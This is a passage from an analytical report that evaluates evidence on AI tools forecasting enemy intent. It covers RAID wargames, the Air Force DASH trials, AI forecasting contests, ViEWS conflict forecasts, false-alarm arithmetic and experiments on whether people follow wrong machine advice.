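The average scores support a similar conclusion. Ownby and Kott report a standard deviation of 10 points and a significance of 81 percent. If the 10 points measure how much the gap varied from pair to pair, the standard error over nine pairs is 10/√9, or about 3.3 points. The observed gap was 3.2 points, slightly less than one standard error. Luck alone would produce a gap at least that large nearly one time in five, which agrees with the 81 percent. If RAID really were 3.2 points better, the experimenters would have needed about 60 pairs for a four in five chance of passing the usual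 significance test.

The same figures better support the claim that RAID was about as good as the staff. They make it fairly unlikely that RAID was more than 3 points worse, which is a respectable result for a program doing the work of four people. The organisers also excluded a few pairs, with good reason, because something had contaminated the comparison. But Ownby and Kott do not give the scores of those pairs, and with only 18 left, a few more could have changed the result.

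Two rules of the 2005 games limit what the scores can show about forecasting:

- Both sides could see every unit on the map, "much like a chess game". Participants said that RAID never forgot a team or let one event distract it, and this is a large advantage when there are dozens of visible teams to follow. Red also had no way to hide, so feints and other misdirection were its only means of deception.
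- The commander had to follow RAID's general recommendations and could deviate only as needed to carry them out. This ensured that the score reflected the software's advice, but Blue might have won because RAID recommended good moves, even if its forecast was poor. It also meant that the commander had little chance to reject bad advice, so the games cannot show how often a commander would have caught a wrong prediction.

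### Experts as the standard

RAID caught 44 percent of the feints, while the human experts caught 33 percent. Kott and Milks compared the software with humans because a score against the truth alone also depends on how cunning the enemy is. They considered using real battles, but found very few with reliable records of where the enemy had been. Exercises with real troops were expensive and hard to control. A computer wargame kept an exact record, and the staff's results gave a measure of how hard each problem was.

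A human staff is a demanding benchmark only if it performs well. Kott, Buchler and Schaefer (2015), in *Kinetic and Cyber*, report that RAID's average error was lower than the staff's, even though RAID lacked their experience and intuition. The necessary information was evidently available, but the staff did not make full use of it. They often applied a pattern or doctrine they had learned earlier and discounted evidence that Red was doing something else, which led to gross errors when Red innovated quickly.

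The staff thus shared a weakness with follow-the-leader. Their mistakes also show that understanding context, which Probasco and colleagues count as the analysts' advantage, can become a fixed pattern. This does not refute the argument about scarce data, though, because RAID's knowledge was built in rather than learned.

Kott and colleagues found that the more often staff members collaborated, the less accurate their estimates were. They suggest that discussion used up attention. The staff may also have talked more when a battle was confusing, in which case the confusion caused the errors. In one experiment from a related DARPA programme, researchers examined seven episodes of collaboration. Three improved the commander's understanding, two distracted from something more important, and two reinforced a mistaken reading.

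A commander at this level would not normally have a dedicated staff during a street battle, so Ownby and Kott created one to compare with RAID. An army deciding whether to buy the software would also find it useful to know how the commander did with no advice, and how the staff did when they could use RAID. Even if RAID outperforms four hurried advisers, it may add little to what a good commander can see alone.

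Kott and colleagues report that Blue tended to score higher in games where its estimate of Red's position and intent was more accurate. This supports the idea behind RAID, although the 2005 scores were too few to establish that the software won more battles.

### Games with most of the enemy hidden

In later experiments, the two sides could no longer see each other's whole force. Before the game, each side learned the location and strength of only about 20 to 25 percent of it. After that, Blue had to rely on what its simulated soldiers and sensors reported, such as machine-gun fire from a window. Kott and Milks used these games to compare how well RAID and the staff worked out where Red's forces were.

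The experimenters scored each estimate by imagining a circle around every position where RAID or the staff had placed an enemy, then enlarging all the circles together until they contained half of Red's actual positions. The score was the final radius, so lower was better.

| Measure | RAID | Human staff |
|---|---|---|
| Radius achieved by 60% of estimates | 76 m or less | 115 m or less |
| Share of estimates with a radius of 50 m or less | 33.9% | 9.6% |

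This is a larger lead than the overall scores showed in 2005, and RAID achieved it with the kind of incomplete reports that a real commander receives. But RAID was estimating where Red was at that moment, not what Red would do next. A commander with a correct estimate that ten insurgents are in a school still does not know whether they will attack from it or slip away.

Kott and Milks point out that their measure counts only the best-located half of Red's force, and that using 60 percent instead could lead to significantly different conclusions. So an estimate could score well while missing every team waiting in ambush, as long as it located the others.

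The measure, as they describe it, also does not penalise scattered guesses. Suppose someone with no information places 20 guesses in an even grid over one square kilometre, and Red's teams are spread evenly over the same area. Circles with a radius of about 89 metres around the guesses would cover half the area, and so about half the teams. That would beat at least two fifths of the staff's estimates. Over four square kilometres, the blind grid would score about 178 metres, which is worse than most of the staff's estimates. Kott and Milks give four square kilometres as the typical battle area, but the 2005 games each used only a quarter of a map that size. Real insurgents would also cluster around their targets, so this is only a rough guide. Still, it suggests that the comparison should have included a blind guess as well as the human staff.

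The Army later tried RAID in exercises with real soldiers and vehicles at Fort Monmouth, New Jersey. A company commander used it while riding in a command vehicle, and it marked likely ambushes and escape routes. Kott and Milks give no accuracy figures for these exercises.

### A red cell with no reason to adapt

RAID's test was harder than StratFormer's, because StratFormer's twelve poker opponents never changed how they played. The red cell, which Kott and Milks describe as "hard-to-anticipate", was free to invent tactics and lay ambushes. RAID's results therefore show that software can follow a creative human opponent, at least in short battles with known forces and weapons.

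Keeping the red cell unaware of RAID made the comparison fairer, but it also meant that Red was trying to outwit a Blue commander and had no reason to look for weaknesses in the software. The attackers who beat KataGo, by contrast, had been able to practise against it. RAID's developers used the wargame simulator to study the tactics of both sides, but Red learned nothing about the software.

A red commander who knew that RAID was estimating each team's mood could have ordered one team to hang back and seem frightened, wait for Blue to leave its flank open, and then attack. Red would have given up almost nothing by trying this. The "cowardly" team that never attacked is not evidence that such a trick would fail, because its players did not know that Blue was reading their mood.

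In a direct test, the experimenters would tell the red cell when it was facing RAID, show it the software's predictions after each game and let it play again. They could do the same with the human staff's predictions and see whether the software's error or the staff's grew faster. The published RAID results include no such series. Kott, who worked at DARPA while RAID was under way, co-wrote all of these accounts, so they are not independent assessments.

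### The US Air Force's DASH experiments

In 2025, the US Air Force began another series of trials, called the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming, or DASH. Software companies have about two weeks to build AI tools and try them with air battle managers, who direct aircraft and weapons during a fight. The tools suggest what Blue could do, but do not estimate what the enemy intends. The trials are relevant here because the Air Force compared the tools with people working unaided, and officers have described some of the tools' mistakes.

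*Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* (Henley, 2025), an account from an Air Force public affairs office, describes the first experiment, held in April 2025. Battle managers worked through a scenario unaided, then similar ones with the new tools. They made decisions seven times faster with the tools, and an officer rated the software's errors "on par with human error". Because the unaided run always came first, practice may explain part of the improvement.

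In the second experiment, in July, the tools chose weapons for given targets. Major General Robert Claude told reporters that they produced ten plans in about eight seconds, while people produced three in about 16 minutes (Breaking Defense, *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can*, 2025). Some of the software's plans would not have worked. In The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, the general gives the example of the software recommending a weapon with an infrared sensor without taking account of cloud. Such a plan could look sensible to anyone who had not checked the weather.

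Henley's official account, *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*, is more favourable. It reports that the software was about as accurate as people, and that one change to a tool's algorithm would have raised its share of valid recommendations from 70 percent to more than 90. The two accounts are compatible, since people working under pressure also produce bad plans. But the tool's developers did not discover the fault behind the 70 percent figure until the trial.

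Battle managers found some of the errors by using the tools with the developers sitting next to them. DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame*, by a reporter who watched part of the event, cites a captain who mentioned inaccurate results and messages that the software failed to recognise. The developers could then correct the tool before the next 45-minute simulation. In a real operation, the battle manager would have to notice the error without the developers' help and in time to stop the strike.

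The amount of output makes this harder. Two companies' tools each generated more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in one hour. If 30 percent were invalid, 6,000 solutions would include 1,800 bad ones, and a person checking them all within an hour would have 0.6 seconds for each. The tools ranked their solutions, so people would probably look mainly at the top few. The error rate among those matters most, but the published accounts do not give it.

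### The 97 percent result

The third experiment took place in September 2025. Henley reports in *Human-machine teaming in battle management* that 97 percent of the best tool's plans were viable and tactically valid, compared with 48 percent of people's plans. The people took about 19 minutes, and the software took less than one.

Colonel John Ohlund, who ran the experiment, listed several caveats in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026). The organisers deliberately chose problems outside the participants' usual training, such as protecting a drifting Navy ship. One participant had only two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. Everyone received about 20 pages of documents beforehand, and people forgot parts of them under pressure. The company behind the best tool cleaned up every spreadsheet and translated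 the written guidance into a form its software could use. None of the six companies' tools was ready for operational use.

Reporting only the best tool's score also exaggerates the performance a buyer should expect. Suppose seven tools were equally good, each with an 80 percent chance of producing a valid plan, and the judges scored 20 plans from each. The top score would average about 91 percent, but the tool that earned it would probably score around 80 percent in the next trial. Luck is unlikely to explain the whole gap between 97 and 48 percent. Still, a fair comparison would either set the average tool against the average person or test the winning tool again on new problems.

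Weather may also have helped the software. The simulation could not fully represent it, so the organisers announced effects such as airfield closures themselves. The software's known error in the second experiment involved cloud and an infrared sensor, and the third experiment may have given it fewer chances to repeat that error.

Ohlund said that his team monitored the outputs and saw no hallucinations, meaning false or irrelevant statements that a language model presents as fact. This is encouraging, but reviewers can report only the errors they notice. If the organisers had secretly inserted 50 faulty plans and the reviewers had found 45, the organisers could have estimated that the reviewers were also missing about 10% of the software's own errors.

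A judge's opinion of a plan is also weaker evidence than how the plan performs against an opponent. Officers graded CADET's plans blind and still saw foresight in them that the software did not have. The accounts of DASH do not mention even blind grading, or a red team that studied the tools and tried to mislead them. DASH is much better evidence that software can produce plans quickly than that those plans would work against an enemy who expected them.

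In May 2026, the Air Force linked three tools from different companies. One identified what was happening, another matched weapons or other capabilities to it, and the last generated plans. Errors can build up in such a chain. If each tool were right 90 percent of the time and their errors were unrelated, all three would be right about 73 percent of the time. In DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools*, Ohlund reported a significant gain in speed, but the analysis was still under way and he gave no error rates. According to ExecutiveGov's *DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment*, the Air Force designed the series so that tools that pass its trials can move to the classified networks where crews would use them in operations.

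## Forecasting real conflicts and political events

Officers judged whether each DASH plan looked sound. Forecasts of public events can be scored without such judgment, because an event either happens by a deadline or doesn't. Forecasting contests collect probabilities in advance and score them afterwards.

### Scoring a probability

The Brier score is the squared gap between a forecast probability and the result, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. These three questions are invented:

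| Question | Forecast | Result | Squared gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will parliament pass the budget by June? | 90% | yes | 0.01 |
| Will the ceasefire last the month? | 70% | no | 0.49 |
| Will the minister resign? | 20% | no | 0.04 |

The average score is 0.18. Lower is better, and answering 50 percent every time scores 0.25. Exaggerating worsens the expected score. For example, a forecaster who believes that an event has a 70 percent chance expects to score 0.21 by answering 70 percent and 0.25 by answering 90 percent.

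A forecaster's score also depends on how hard the questions are. Anyone can score well by predicting that a stable government will survive the week, so comparing forecasters fairly requires either giving them all the same questions or correcting for difficulty.

### AI forecasters against strong human ones

On 5 September 2026, an AI won the Metaculus Cup for the first time. The Cup is a seasonal contest of about four months on the forecasting website Metaculus. Entrants forecast things like the price of Brent crude and the spread of a hantavirus outbreak. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that AIs also came second and fifth among hundreds of entrants. Jeffrey Liang built the winning bot in less than 150 hours.

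The report doesn't give the number of questions or the winning margin, and the human entrants were not necessarily the world's best. The Cup also rewards whoever's forecasts stay closest to the truth for longest, which favours a bot that can update at any hour.

Metaculus ran a more controlled comparison in early 2026. In it, 173 bots, 111 of them from outside developers, forecast on 297 questions. Ten professional forecasters, the Pros, answered 99 of the same questions, and the bots did not see their answers. Metaculus then combined the best bots into one team and the Pros into another. The bot team's average score against the Pros was −1.25, where zero means equal accuracy and a negative score means the Pros did better. The 95 percent confidence interval ran from −4.87 to 2.37, so the difference could easily be due to chance. In the second quarter of 2025, the bots had scored −20.03 on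 93 questions.

On yes-or-no questions, this score is 100 times the natural logarithm of the ratio of the bots' probability for the actual outcome to the Pros' probability. The bots scored −2.51 on the 63 such questions, about what they would have scored by giving 78 percent to outcomes that the Pros gave 80 percent. Their 2025 score of −14.8 corresponds to giving those outcomes 69 percent. The Pros still did better on 64 percent of all the questions, and nine of the ten Pros finished above every individual bot.

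The other main comparison is ForecastBench, which measures AI systems against superforecasters, people with exceptional records in earlier contests. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were no longer statistically distinguishable from the superforecasters. The p-values were 0.41 for the top system, from Cassi AI; 0.16 and 0.15 for two xAI systems; and 0.14 for a Google DeepMind system. A p-value of 0.14 means that if the system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance would produce a gap at least this large in the same direction about 14 percent of the time. These results therefore establish neither a difference in accuracy nor equality.

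According to *The copier line*, an analysis of the benchmark's code, the human score is based on only 57 resolved questions taken from prediction platforms and 521 generated from databases. The two groups have equal weight, so each platform question counts about nine times as much as a database question. Cassi's system now ranks above the superforecasters on the platform questions, which more often require judgement about one-off events. An earlier comparison in Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* had put the superforecasters ahead on these questions by 80.3 to 75.8. Epoch AI explains that 100 on this scale is perfect and 50 is an uninformed guess.

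The superforecasters gave their answers in 2024, and the AI systems have since answered different questions, so ForecastBench adjusts for question difficulty. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that this compares improving software with a fixed human baseline. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, so it has a stake in the comparison, but the Forecasting Research Institute acknowledges the weakness and plans a new round with superforecasters in autumn 2026. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* reports that some superforecasters also objected that new AI systems enter every two weeks, so one will eventually pass the human score by chance.

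Some researchers test forecasting software on questions about past events instead of waiting for new ones. *Agentic Forecasting using Sequential Bayesian Updating of Linguistic Beliefs* reports a score of 71.0 for its system on 400 such questions, against 70.9 for the superforecasters. *AI forecasting in 2026* cautions against trusting such results, because information about the outcome can leak into the test. *When AI Navigates the Fog of War* (2026) cites evidence that telling a model to pretend it doesn't know the outcome does not reliably fix this problem. The live contests are therefore better evidence, and they suggest that the best AI systems are now nearly as accurate as strong human forecasters on public questions about events a few months ahead.

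### Questions that an opponent decides

None of these results separates questions whose outcome a secretive opponent decides from economic or routine questions. Metaculus groups its scores by answer format, and ForecastBench groups them by question source.

In *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025), every model tested scored better on politics and governance than on economics and finance, with more than 80 questions in each category. This doesn't show that hidden intentions are easier to forecast than prices, because a politics category can include elections and votes that nobody is trying to hide, and the economic questions may have been harder.

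Much of the software's advantage comes from reading relevant documents. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with the AI company Preseen, describes how the company's system interpreted Ethiopian election results in Amharic and checked Vatican newsletters for the Pope's travel plans. An attacker tries to keep documents about its plans secret and may publish misleading ones. Karkar and Chopra's *Future Is Unevenly Distributed* (2025) found that giving language models news articles improved their forecasts in some subjects and worsened them in others, partly because the models gave too much weight to rumours.

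*The Limits of LLM Forecasting* (2026) tested two language models on 660 cases of whether armed conflict would escalate in various countries. Both models did worse than a logistic regression, a simple statistical formula, in every group of countries where any escalation occurred. The regression used only eleven numbers about recent events and was not given the country's name. In the conflicts with the least media coverage, a Llama model with 70 billion parameters predicted escalation every time. The test probably understates what the best systems can do, because it mainly examined what the models had learned in training, whereas the contest bots also search the news.

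### How ViEWS forecasts violence

Statistical systems for forecasting conflict are older than these bots. The best known is probably ViEWS, the Violence Early-Warning System, run by researchers in Uppsala and Oslo. *Forecasting fatalities* (2022) describes a version of ViEWS that predicts how many people will die in fighting in each of the next 36 months, by country and by squares of land about 55 kilometres across. ViEWS doesn't try to work out what a commander intends.

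The system starts with monthly death counts going back to 1990 and adds data on democracy, infant mortality, drought, terrain and topics in the news. It fits many separate models to different parts of the data, then combines their forecasts. Most of the models are collections of decision trees, which sort cases by a series of questions, such as whether anyone died in fighting in the area last month. To avoid testing the system on years it has already learned from, the team trains the models on data from 1990 to 2013, uses 2014 to 2017 to decide how much weight each model gets, and tests the system on 2018 to 2021 (Hegre, 2023, *Building and improving VIEWS, a political violence early-warning system*).

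ViEWS does well in wars already under way. The ViEWS paper *Forecasting fatalities in armed conflict* (2022) reports a trial on forecasts a year ahead. When the system predicted more than 300 deaths in a country in a month, there were usually at least 200. Past violence accounts for about 90 percent of the variation in its predictions, though this figure doesn't measure their accuracy. Past violence is a useful guide because wars tend to continue, as fighting brings in weapons, drives out people and money, and weakens the state.

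New wars are much harder to predict. About 87 percent of the monthly country records show no deaths, so a country about to go to war can have the same row of zeros as one that will stay peaceful for decades. Measures that change slowly, such as infant mortality, can show which countries are at risk, but not which month a war will start. Hegre adds that the underlying risk can't be observed until fighting breaks out.

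The team's method of scoring makes this worse. Hegre's main measure is the squared error of ln(Y + 1), where Y is the number of deaths, and he notes that it tends to favour models that predict no change. Suppose a peaceful country has a 1 percent chance of a war that kills 1,000 people next month. The forecast with the best expected score is the one whose logarithm equals the average logarithm:

ln(Ŷ + 1) = 0.01 × ln(1,001) ≈ 0.069, so Ŷ ≈ 0.07 deaths

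A reader who saw a forecast of 0.07 deaths when the true average is 10 would learn nothing about the danger of 1,000 deaths. *The 2023/24 VIEWS Prediction challenge* (Hegre, Vesco and colleagues, 2025) therefore asked 13 teams to forecast the probability of each possible death toll instead of a single number. In the previous competition, a rule that always predicted no change beat most of the models on common measures.

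Continuing wars also cause forecasting errors. *The geometry of conflict* (2026) compares forecasts for the border between Kenya and Somalia in the first half of 2023. The ViEWS map closely resembled a slightly blurred map of the previous year's deaths. It predicted more than seven deaths in 19 squares, but only 7 squares had that many. ShapeFinder, which looks for similar patterns in earlier conflicts, predicted 8 such squares.

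Mueller and Rauh (2019), in *The Hard Problem of Prediction for Conflict Prevention*, look for warning signs of conflict in newspaper articles, because the news may change before anyone has died. This gives a model some way to distinguish between peaceful countries by their risk of conflict. However, many governments control their newspapers, so this also gives them another sign to manipulate.

### Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022

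ViEWS published no forecast for Ukraine before the invasion, because it covered only Africa and the Middle East at the time. Human forecasters had been following the Russian build-up for months. Metaculus' *Ukraine Conflict* (2022) has a table listing, for each date, its users' combined forecast that Russia would invade in 2022 and the Brier score of that forecast.

| Date | Chance of invasion | Brier score |
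|---|---|---|
| 12 December | 35% | 0.42 |
| 18 January | 52% | 0.23 |
| 12 February | 65% | 0.12 |
| 19 February | 75% | 0.06 |
| 22 February | 89% | 0.01 |

Metaculus describes this as a steady increase, but Astral Codex Ten's *Ukraine Warcasting* (2022) puts the Metaculus forecast at 44 percent on 31 January and 49 percent on 2 February. Either the forecast dipped or the figures come from different questions. Manifold, a prediction market that uses play money, was at only 36 percent on 14 February.

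Some final figures on other sites make the forecasts look more accurate than they were. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will Russia invade Ukraine by December 31, 2022?* (2021) shows a final forecast of 88.53 percent from 174 people, but the question stayed open until four days after the invasion began. Good Judgment Open (2021) shows 100 percent for a similar question, but that figure dates from after the outcome was known. The forecasters also had information from governments. The background to RAND's question, written in December, already described a US intelligence report of Russian plans to invade with 175,000 troops.

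Many experts on Russia and war expected no full-scale invasion. According to *Utility-based predictions of military escalation*, most of them reasoned that an invasion would bring sanctions, isolation and a long war, so the Russian government would avoid it. They were right about these consequences but underestimated how much risk the government would accept and how badly it would misjudge the war. The convoy model with the costly southern road has the same weakness, since it predicts Red's choice only if Red also knows the costs and weighs them as Blue expects.

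The forecasters predicted the fighting less accurately than they had predicted the decision to invade. A few days into the war, Metaculus users gave Kyiv a 69 percent chance of falling by 1 April, down from as much as 90 percent on the first day, but the city didn't fall. They judged Russia's intent better than its capability, even though capability is supposed to be easier to assess. A single forecast of 89 percent before one invasion can't show how often such forecasts are right.

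### Why most alarms about rare attacks are false

By February 2022, the visible build-up had made an invasion far more likely than in an ordinary month. Attacks without such a build-up are harder to predict. Suppose the chance of an attack in any month is 0.1 percent, and a warning system raises the alarm before 90 percent of attacks but also in 5 percent of months without an attack.

In 100,000 such months there would be 100 attacks and 99,900 quiet months. The system would raise 90 correct alarms and 4,995 false ones, so the chance that an alarm precedes an attack is

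90 / (90 + 4,995) ≈ 1.8%

Now suppose the attacker learns to hide its preparations, and the system detects only 10 percent of attacks.

| Attacks detected | Correct alarms | False alarms | Chance of attack after an alarm | Chance of attack after no alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90 | 4,995 | 1.8% | 0.01% |
| 10% | 10 | 4,995 | 0.2% | 0.09% |

Before the concealment, an alarm meant an attack was about 18 times as likely as in an average month, and the absence of an alarm meant a lower risk. Afterwards, an alarm only doubled the risk, and the absence of one barely changed it.

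Blue would struggle to notice the change, because the system would raise about six alarms in ten years with or without it, nearly all of them false, and there would probably be no attack in that time to reveal the problem. The Brier score wouldn't help much either, since a forecaster who used the original system perfectly would average 0.00098, and one who ignored it and always answered 0.1 percent would average 0.00100.

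An alarm that is usually false can still be worth acting on. A 1.8 percent chance of damage justifies a precaution that would fully prevent it if the damage would cost more than about 57 times as much as the precaution. At 0.2 percent, the damage would have to cost about 500 times as much. Moving a few aircraft might be justified on this basis, but calling up reservists every time probably wouldn't be.

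Reducing false alarms would help more than improving detection. For half of all alarms to be correct, a system with 90 percent detection could raise a false alarm in only about 0.09 percent of quiet months, or about once every 90 years.

### Opponents who read the forecast

Most contest questions concern events that the forecast can't influence, such as how many cars Tesla will deliver. But if a system gives a 90 percent chance that Red will attack, Blue may reinforce the border and Red may call off the attack. The forecast then gets a Brier score of 0.81, which is very poor, although it may have been correct when the system made it and may have prevented a war.

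Blue would therefore get more use from a conditional forecast, such as the chance that Red attacks if Blue reinforces the border. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier. The experts consulted for the article thought AI was still behind the best superforecasters on conditional questions. These forecasts are also difficult to score, because Blue either reinforces the border or doesn't, and nobody finds out what would have happened otherwise.

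Red can use the same forecasting services. According to the Hindustan Times, the company FutureSearch needs ten minutes and a few dollars to produce a forecast. Red could write several versions of the news reports that its troop movements might cause, ask for the chance of an attack under each, and choose the movements that get the lowest forecast. The contests and benchmarks described here did not test forecasters against an opponent who prepared this way.

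## Experiments on whether people catch wrong machine advice

Forecasting contests score the software's forecasts unchanged. In a headquarters, a person reads the forecast first and can overrule it, which helps only if that person can tell good output from bad. Researchers test whether people can do this by giving them advice that is sometimes wrong and counting how often they follow it. Participants mostly have to recognise something, such as an aircraft or a tumour, because the researcher then knows the right answer. In none of the experiments described here do participants forecast an enemy's intent, which is usually harder to check.

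### Friendly or enemy aircraft

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, had about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, decide whether aircraft belonged to their own country's military or to an enemy's. Each person went through these steps:

1. The person learned which features distinguish the two sides' aircraft, then practised on five of them without a time limit and found out after each one whether the answer was right.
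2. An aircraft appeared with some features partly or fully hidden, and the person had seven or ten seconds to call it friendly or enemy.
3. A "team member" gave its own identification. The text described it as either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and as either extensively tested and trained for the task or still in testing and training.
4. The person kept the first answer or changed it.

After the practice, everyone judged ten aircraft, five at an easier level and five at a harder one. Who gave the advice and whether it was right were both random. In some rounds people got no advice, and their first answer stood. The task was difficult, with people averaging 2.65 correct answers on the five practice aircraft, compared with 2.5 expected from guessing.

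Horowitz and Kahn studied how familiarity with AI affects reliance on it. They combined quiz answers, experience of programming and AI products, and exposure to AI in the news into an index of AI background. People at the bottom of the index changed their answers 20 percent of the time after advice from the AI. The rate peaked at 25 percent partway up the index and fell to 16 percent at the top. They compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it. In their account, beginners are wary of AI, people with some knowledge rely on it too much, and people who know it well rely on it about as much as they should.

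The fall at the top is less certain than these figures suggest. They come from a statistical model in which a score of x on the index changes the logarithm of the odds of switching by

1.289x − 1.547x²

At x = 1, this lowers the rate from 20 percent to 16. But the highest score in the sample was 0.86, where the formula gives about 19 percent, almost the same as for beginners. The curve starts to fall only at about 0.42, and three quarters of the people scored below about 0.31. The unadjusted averages also fell at higher scores, so the decline may be real, but the evidence for it comes from a fairly small part of the sample.

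People who switched answers often may also have been correcting errors, since about half of the advice was right. Horowitz and Kahn checked this for people who had done badly during practice. When these people switched to agree with the AI, the switch improved their answer about 50 percent of the time among those with the least AI background, and nearly 70 percent among those with the most. Guessing and then following random advice would give 50 percent. People who knew more about AI therefore seem to have chosen better when to follow it, though they may also have been better at recognising aircraft.

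### West Point cadets and the public

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy for future officers. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. They focused on the easier rounds, in which people could check the AI's advice by comparing the picture with a guide.

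| Measure | Public | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Easier rounds with AI advice | 1,592 | 516 |
| Switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice, as a share of all these rounds | 9.0% | 3.9% |
| Same, as a share of rounds with wrong advice (adjusted) | 18.2% | 8.3% |
| "Rejected" correct advice, as a share of all these rounds | 45.1% | 44.4% |

The adjusted rates are about twice as high because they count only the rounds in which the advice was wrong, which were about half the total. The cadets followed wrong advice in 20 of 516 rounds, or 3.9 percent. Over half as many rounds, the rate would be 7.8 percent. The regression behind the adjusted rates also accounts for age, sex, practice scores, AI background and attitudes to AI, but this changes the figures only a little.

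Even the adjusted rates understate how easily people can be misled, because when there are only two possible answers, wrong advice contradicts only people whose first answer was right. During practice, the cadets got 77 percent of aircraft right and the public 52 percent. If their first answers in the easier rounds were about as accurate, the public abandoned a right answer about 35 percent of the time when the AI contradicted it (18.2/0.52), and the cadets about 11 percent (8.3/0.77).

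The figures for rejecting correct advice are harder to interpret, because they probably include many people who had already given the right answer and had no reason to switch. The public's figure was 45.1 percent of all rounds. If about half of the advice was correct, the public did not switch in about nine out of ten rounds with correct advice. Kahn and colleagues conclude from these figures that both groups rejected good advice far more often than they followed bad advice.

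The number of rounds also supports this. With 702 people, five easier rounds each and AI advice in four of the nine conditions, there should be about 1,560 rounds with AI advice. The actual count is 1,592, which seems to include the rounds where the AI agreed with the first answer. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure can't separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's own answer, so the experiment is weak evidence about algorithm aversion. Such aversion can also be deadly, as when the crew of the USS Vincennes rejected a correct identification of an airliner in 1988.

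The gap in following wrong advice is probably not due to chance, although the cadets' rate is based on only 20 errors. Its cause is less clear. The public took the survey in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, and many people became more familiar with AI in between. Kahn and colleagues consider the comparison fair because recognising aircraft doesn't depend on knowing about technology. But the public came from nine countries, while the cadets all attended one American academy. The cadets had also volunteered, and fewer than half of those invited completed the survey.

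Kahn and colleagues suggest that West Point's training in AI and decision-making helped, but say they can't prove it. In their regression, AI background did not predict cadets' errors. This counts slightly against AI knowledge as the explanation, though the regression would have missed a pattern in which errors rise and then fall as AI background increases. A better test would be to train a random half of the cadets before the task and the rest afterwards.

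The experiment also can't show how well either group would use a good system. The AI's advice was right half the time on a question with two answers, which is no better than chance, so the best policy was to ignore all of it. If the AI had been right 90 percent of the time, a cadet who was right on 77 percent of aircraft and ignored the advice would have scored 13 percentage points lower than one who always followed it.

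### A robot that disagreed at random

People gave in much more often in a simulated drone mission. Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, showed participants eight aerial photographs for 0.65 seconds each. Four were marked with an enemy symbol and four with a civilian symbol. One photograph then reappeared without its symbol, and the participant had to say which symbol had been on it.

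After the participant answered and rated their confidence, a robot gave its opinion. It agreed in half of the 12 rounds and disagreed in the other half, regardless of who was right. The participant then answered again and decided whether to fire a missile. Nobody learned whether any answer was correct. Beforehand, the researchers had shown participants pictures of children and of the damage from a drone strike so that they would take the task seriously. The robot had told them that it could make mistakes.

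| Measure | Students in a laboratory | Adults online |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 135 | 423 |
| First answers that were right | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Answers reversed when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Final answers that were right when the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |
| Decisions about the missile that went against the first answer when the robot disagreed | 61.9% | 66.7% |

When the robot disagreed, the online group's final answers were right less than half the time. If a person is right 72 percent of the time and a robot contradicts them at random, the robot is wrong in 72 percent of those cases, so a person who gives in usually switches from a right answer to a wrong one. But the robot disagreed in only half of the rounds, and people almost never changed their answers when it agreed. Accuracy over all rounds therefore fell by about half as much as the table shows, from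 72 to roughly 63 percent in the laboratory and from 65 to roughly 53 percent online.

The robot's appearance made little difference. Students gave in about equally often to a life-sized robot in the room and to one projected on a screen. Online, people reversed 67.9 percent of their answers for a humanlike robot and 65.1 percent for a machine that showed its opinion in a text box. People's initial confidence mattered more. Those who kept their answer after a disagreement had rated their initial confidence at about 66 out of 100, compared with about 50 for those who gave in. When the robot agreed, people became about 16 points more confident, even though it agreed at random.

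Holbrook and colleagues conclude that people have a strong tendency to overtrust unreliable AI. However, the participants had little chance to discover that the robot was unreliable. The symbol had disappeared, so they couldn't look again, and they got no feedback. Suppose a participant who was right 72 percent of the time believed that the robot was right 80 percent of the time, and that their errors were unrelated. The robot would then be right in this share of their disagreements:

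(0.28 × 0.80) / (0.28 × 0.80 + 0.72 × 0.20) ≈ 61%

Given that belief, reversing was sensible. The frequent disagreements were only weak evidence that the belief was wrong, because a robot that really was right 80 percent of the time would have about a one in four chance of disagreeing with such a person in at least 6 of 12 rounds.

Because participants couldn't check the robot's advice, the drone experiment doesn't measure automation bias in the strict sense. In the easier aircraft rounds, people could check, and wrong advice swayed them less often. The two experiments differ in too many other ways for the ability to check to explain the whole gap. Holbrook and colleagues note that their task doesn't resemble real military procedures and that future studies should include people with relevant expertise. But an officer who receives a forecast of an enemy's intent may be in much the same position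 as their participants, because the officer can't see intent and learns the outcome too late to check the forecast against it.

### Why people check reliable systems less

Checking takes time, and checking a reliable system rarely turns up an error. If each check takes two minutes, finding an error takes about 20 minutes on average when the system is right 90 percent of the time, and about 200 minutes when it is right 99 percent of the time. *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* describes engineering models of this behaviour, in which people consult an information source more when it is worth more to them and less when it is harder to reach.

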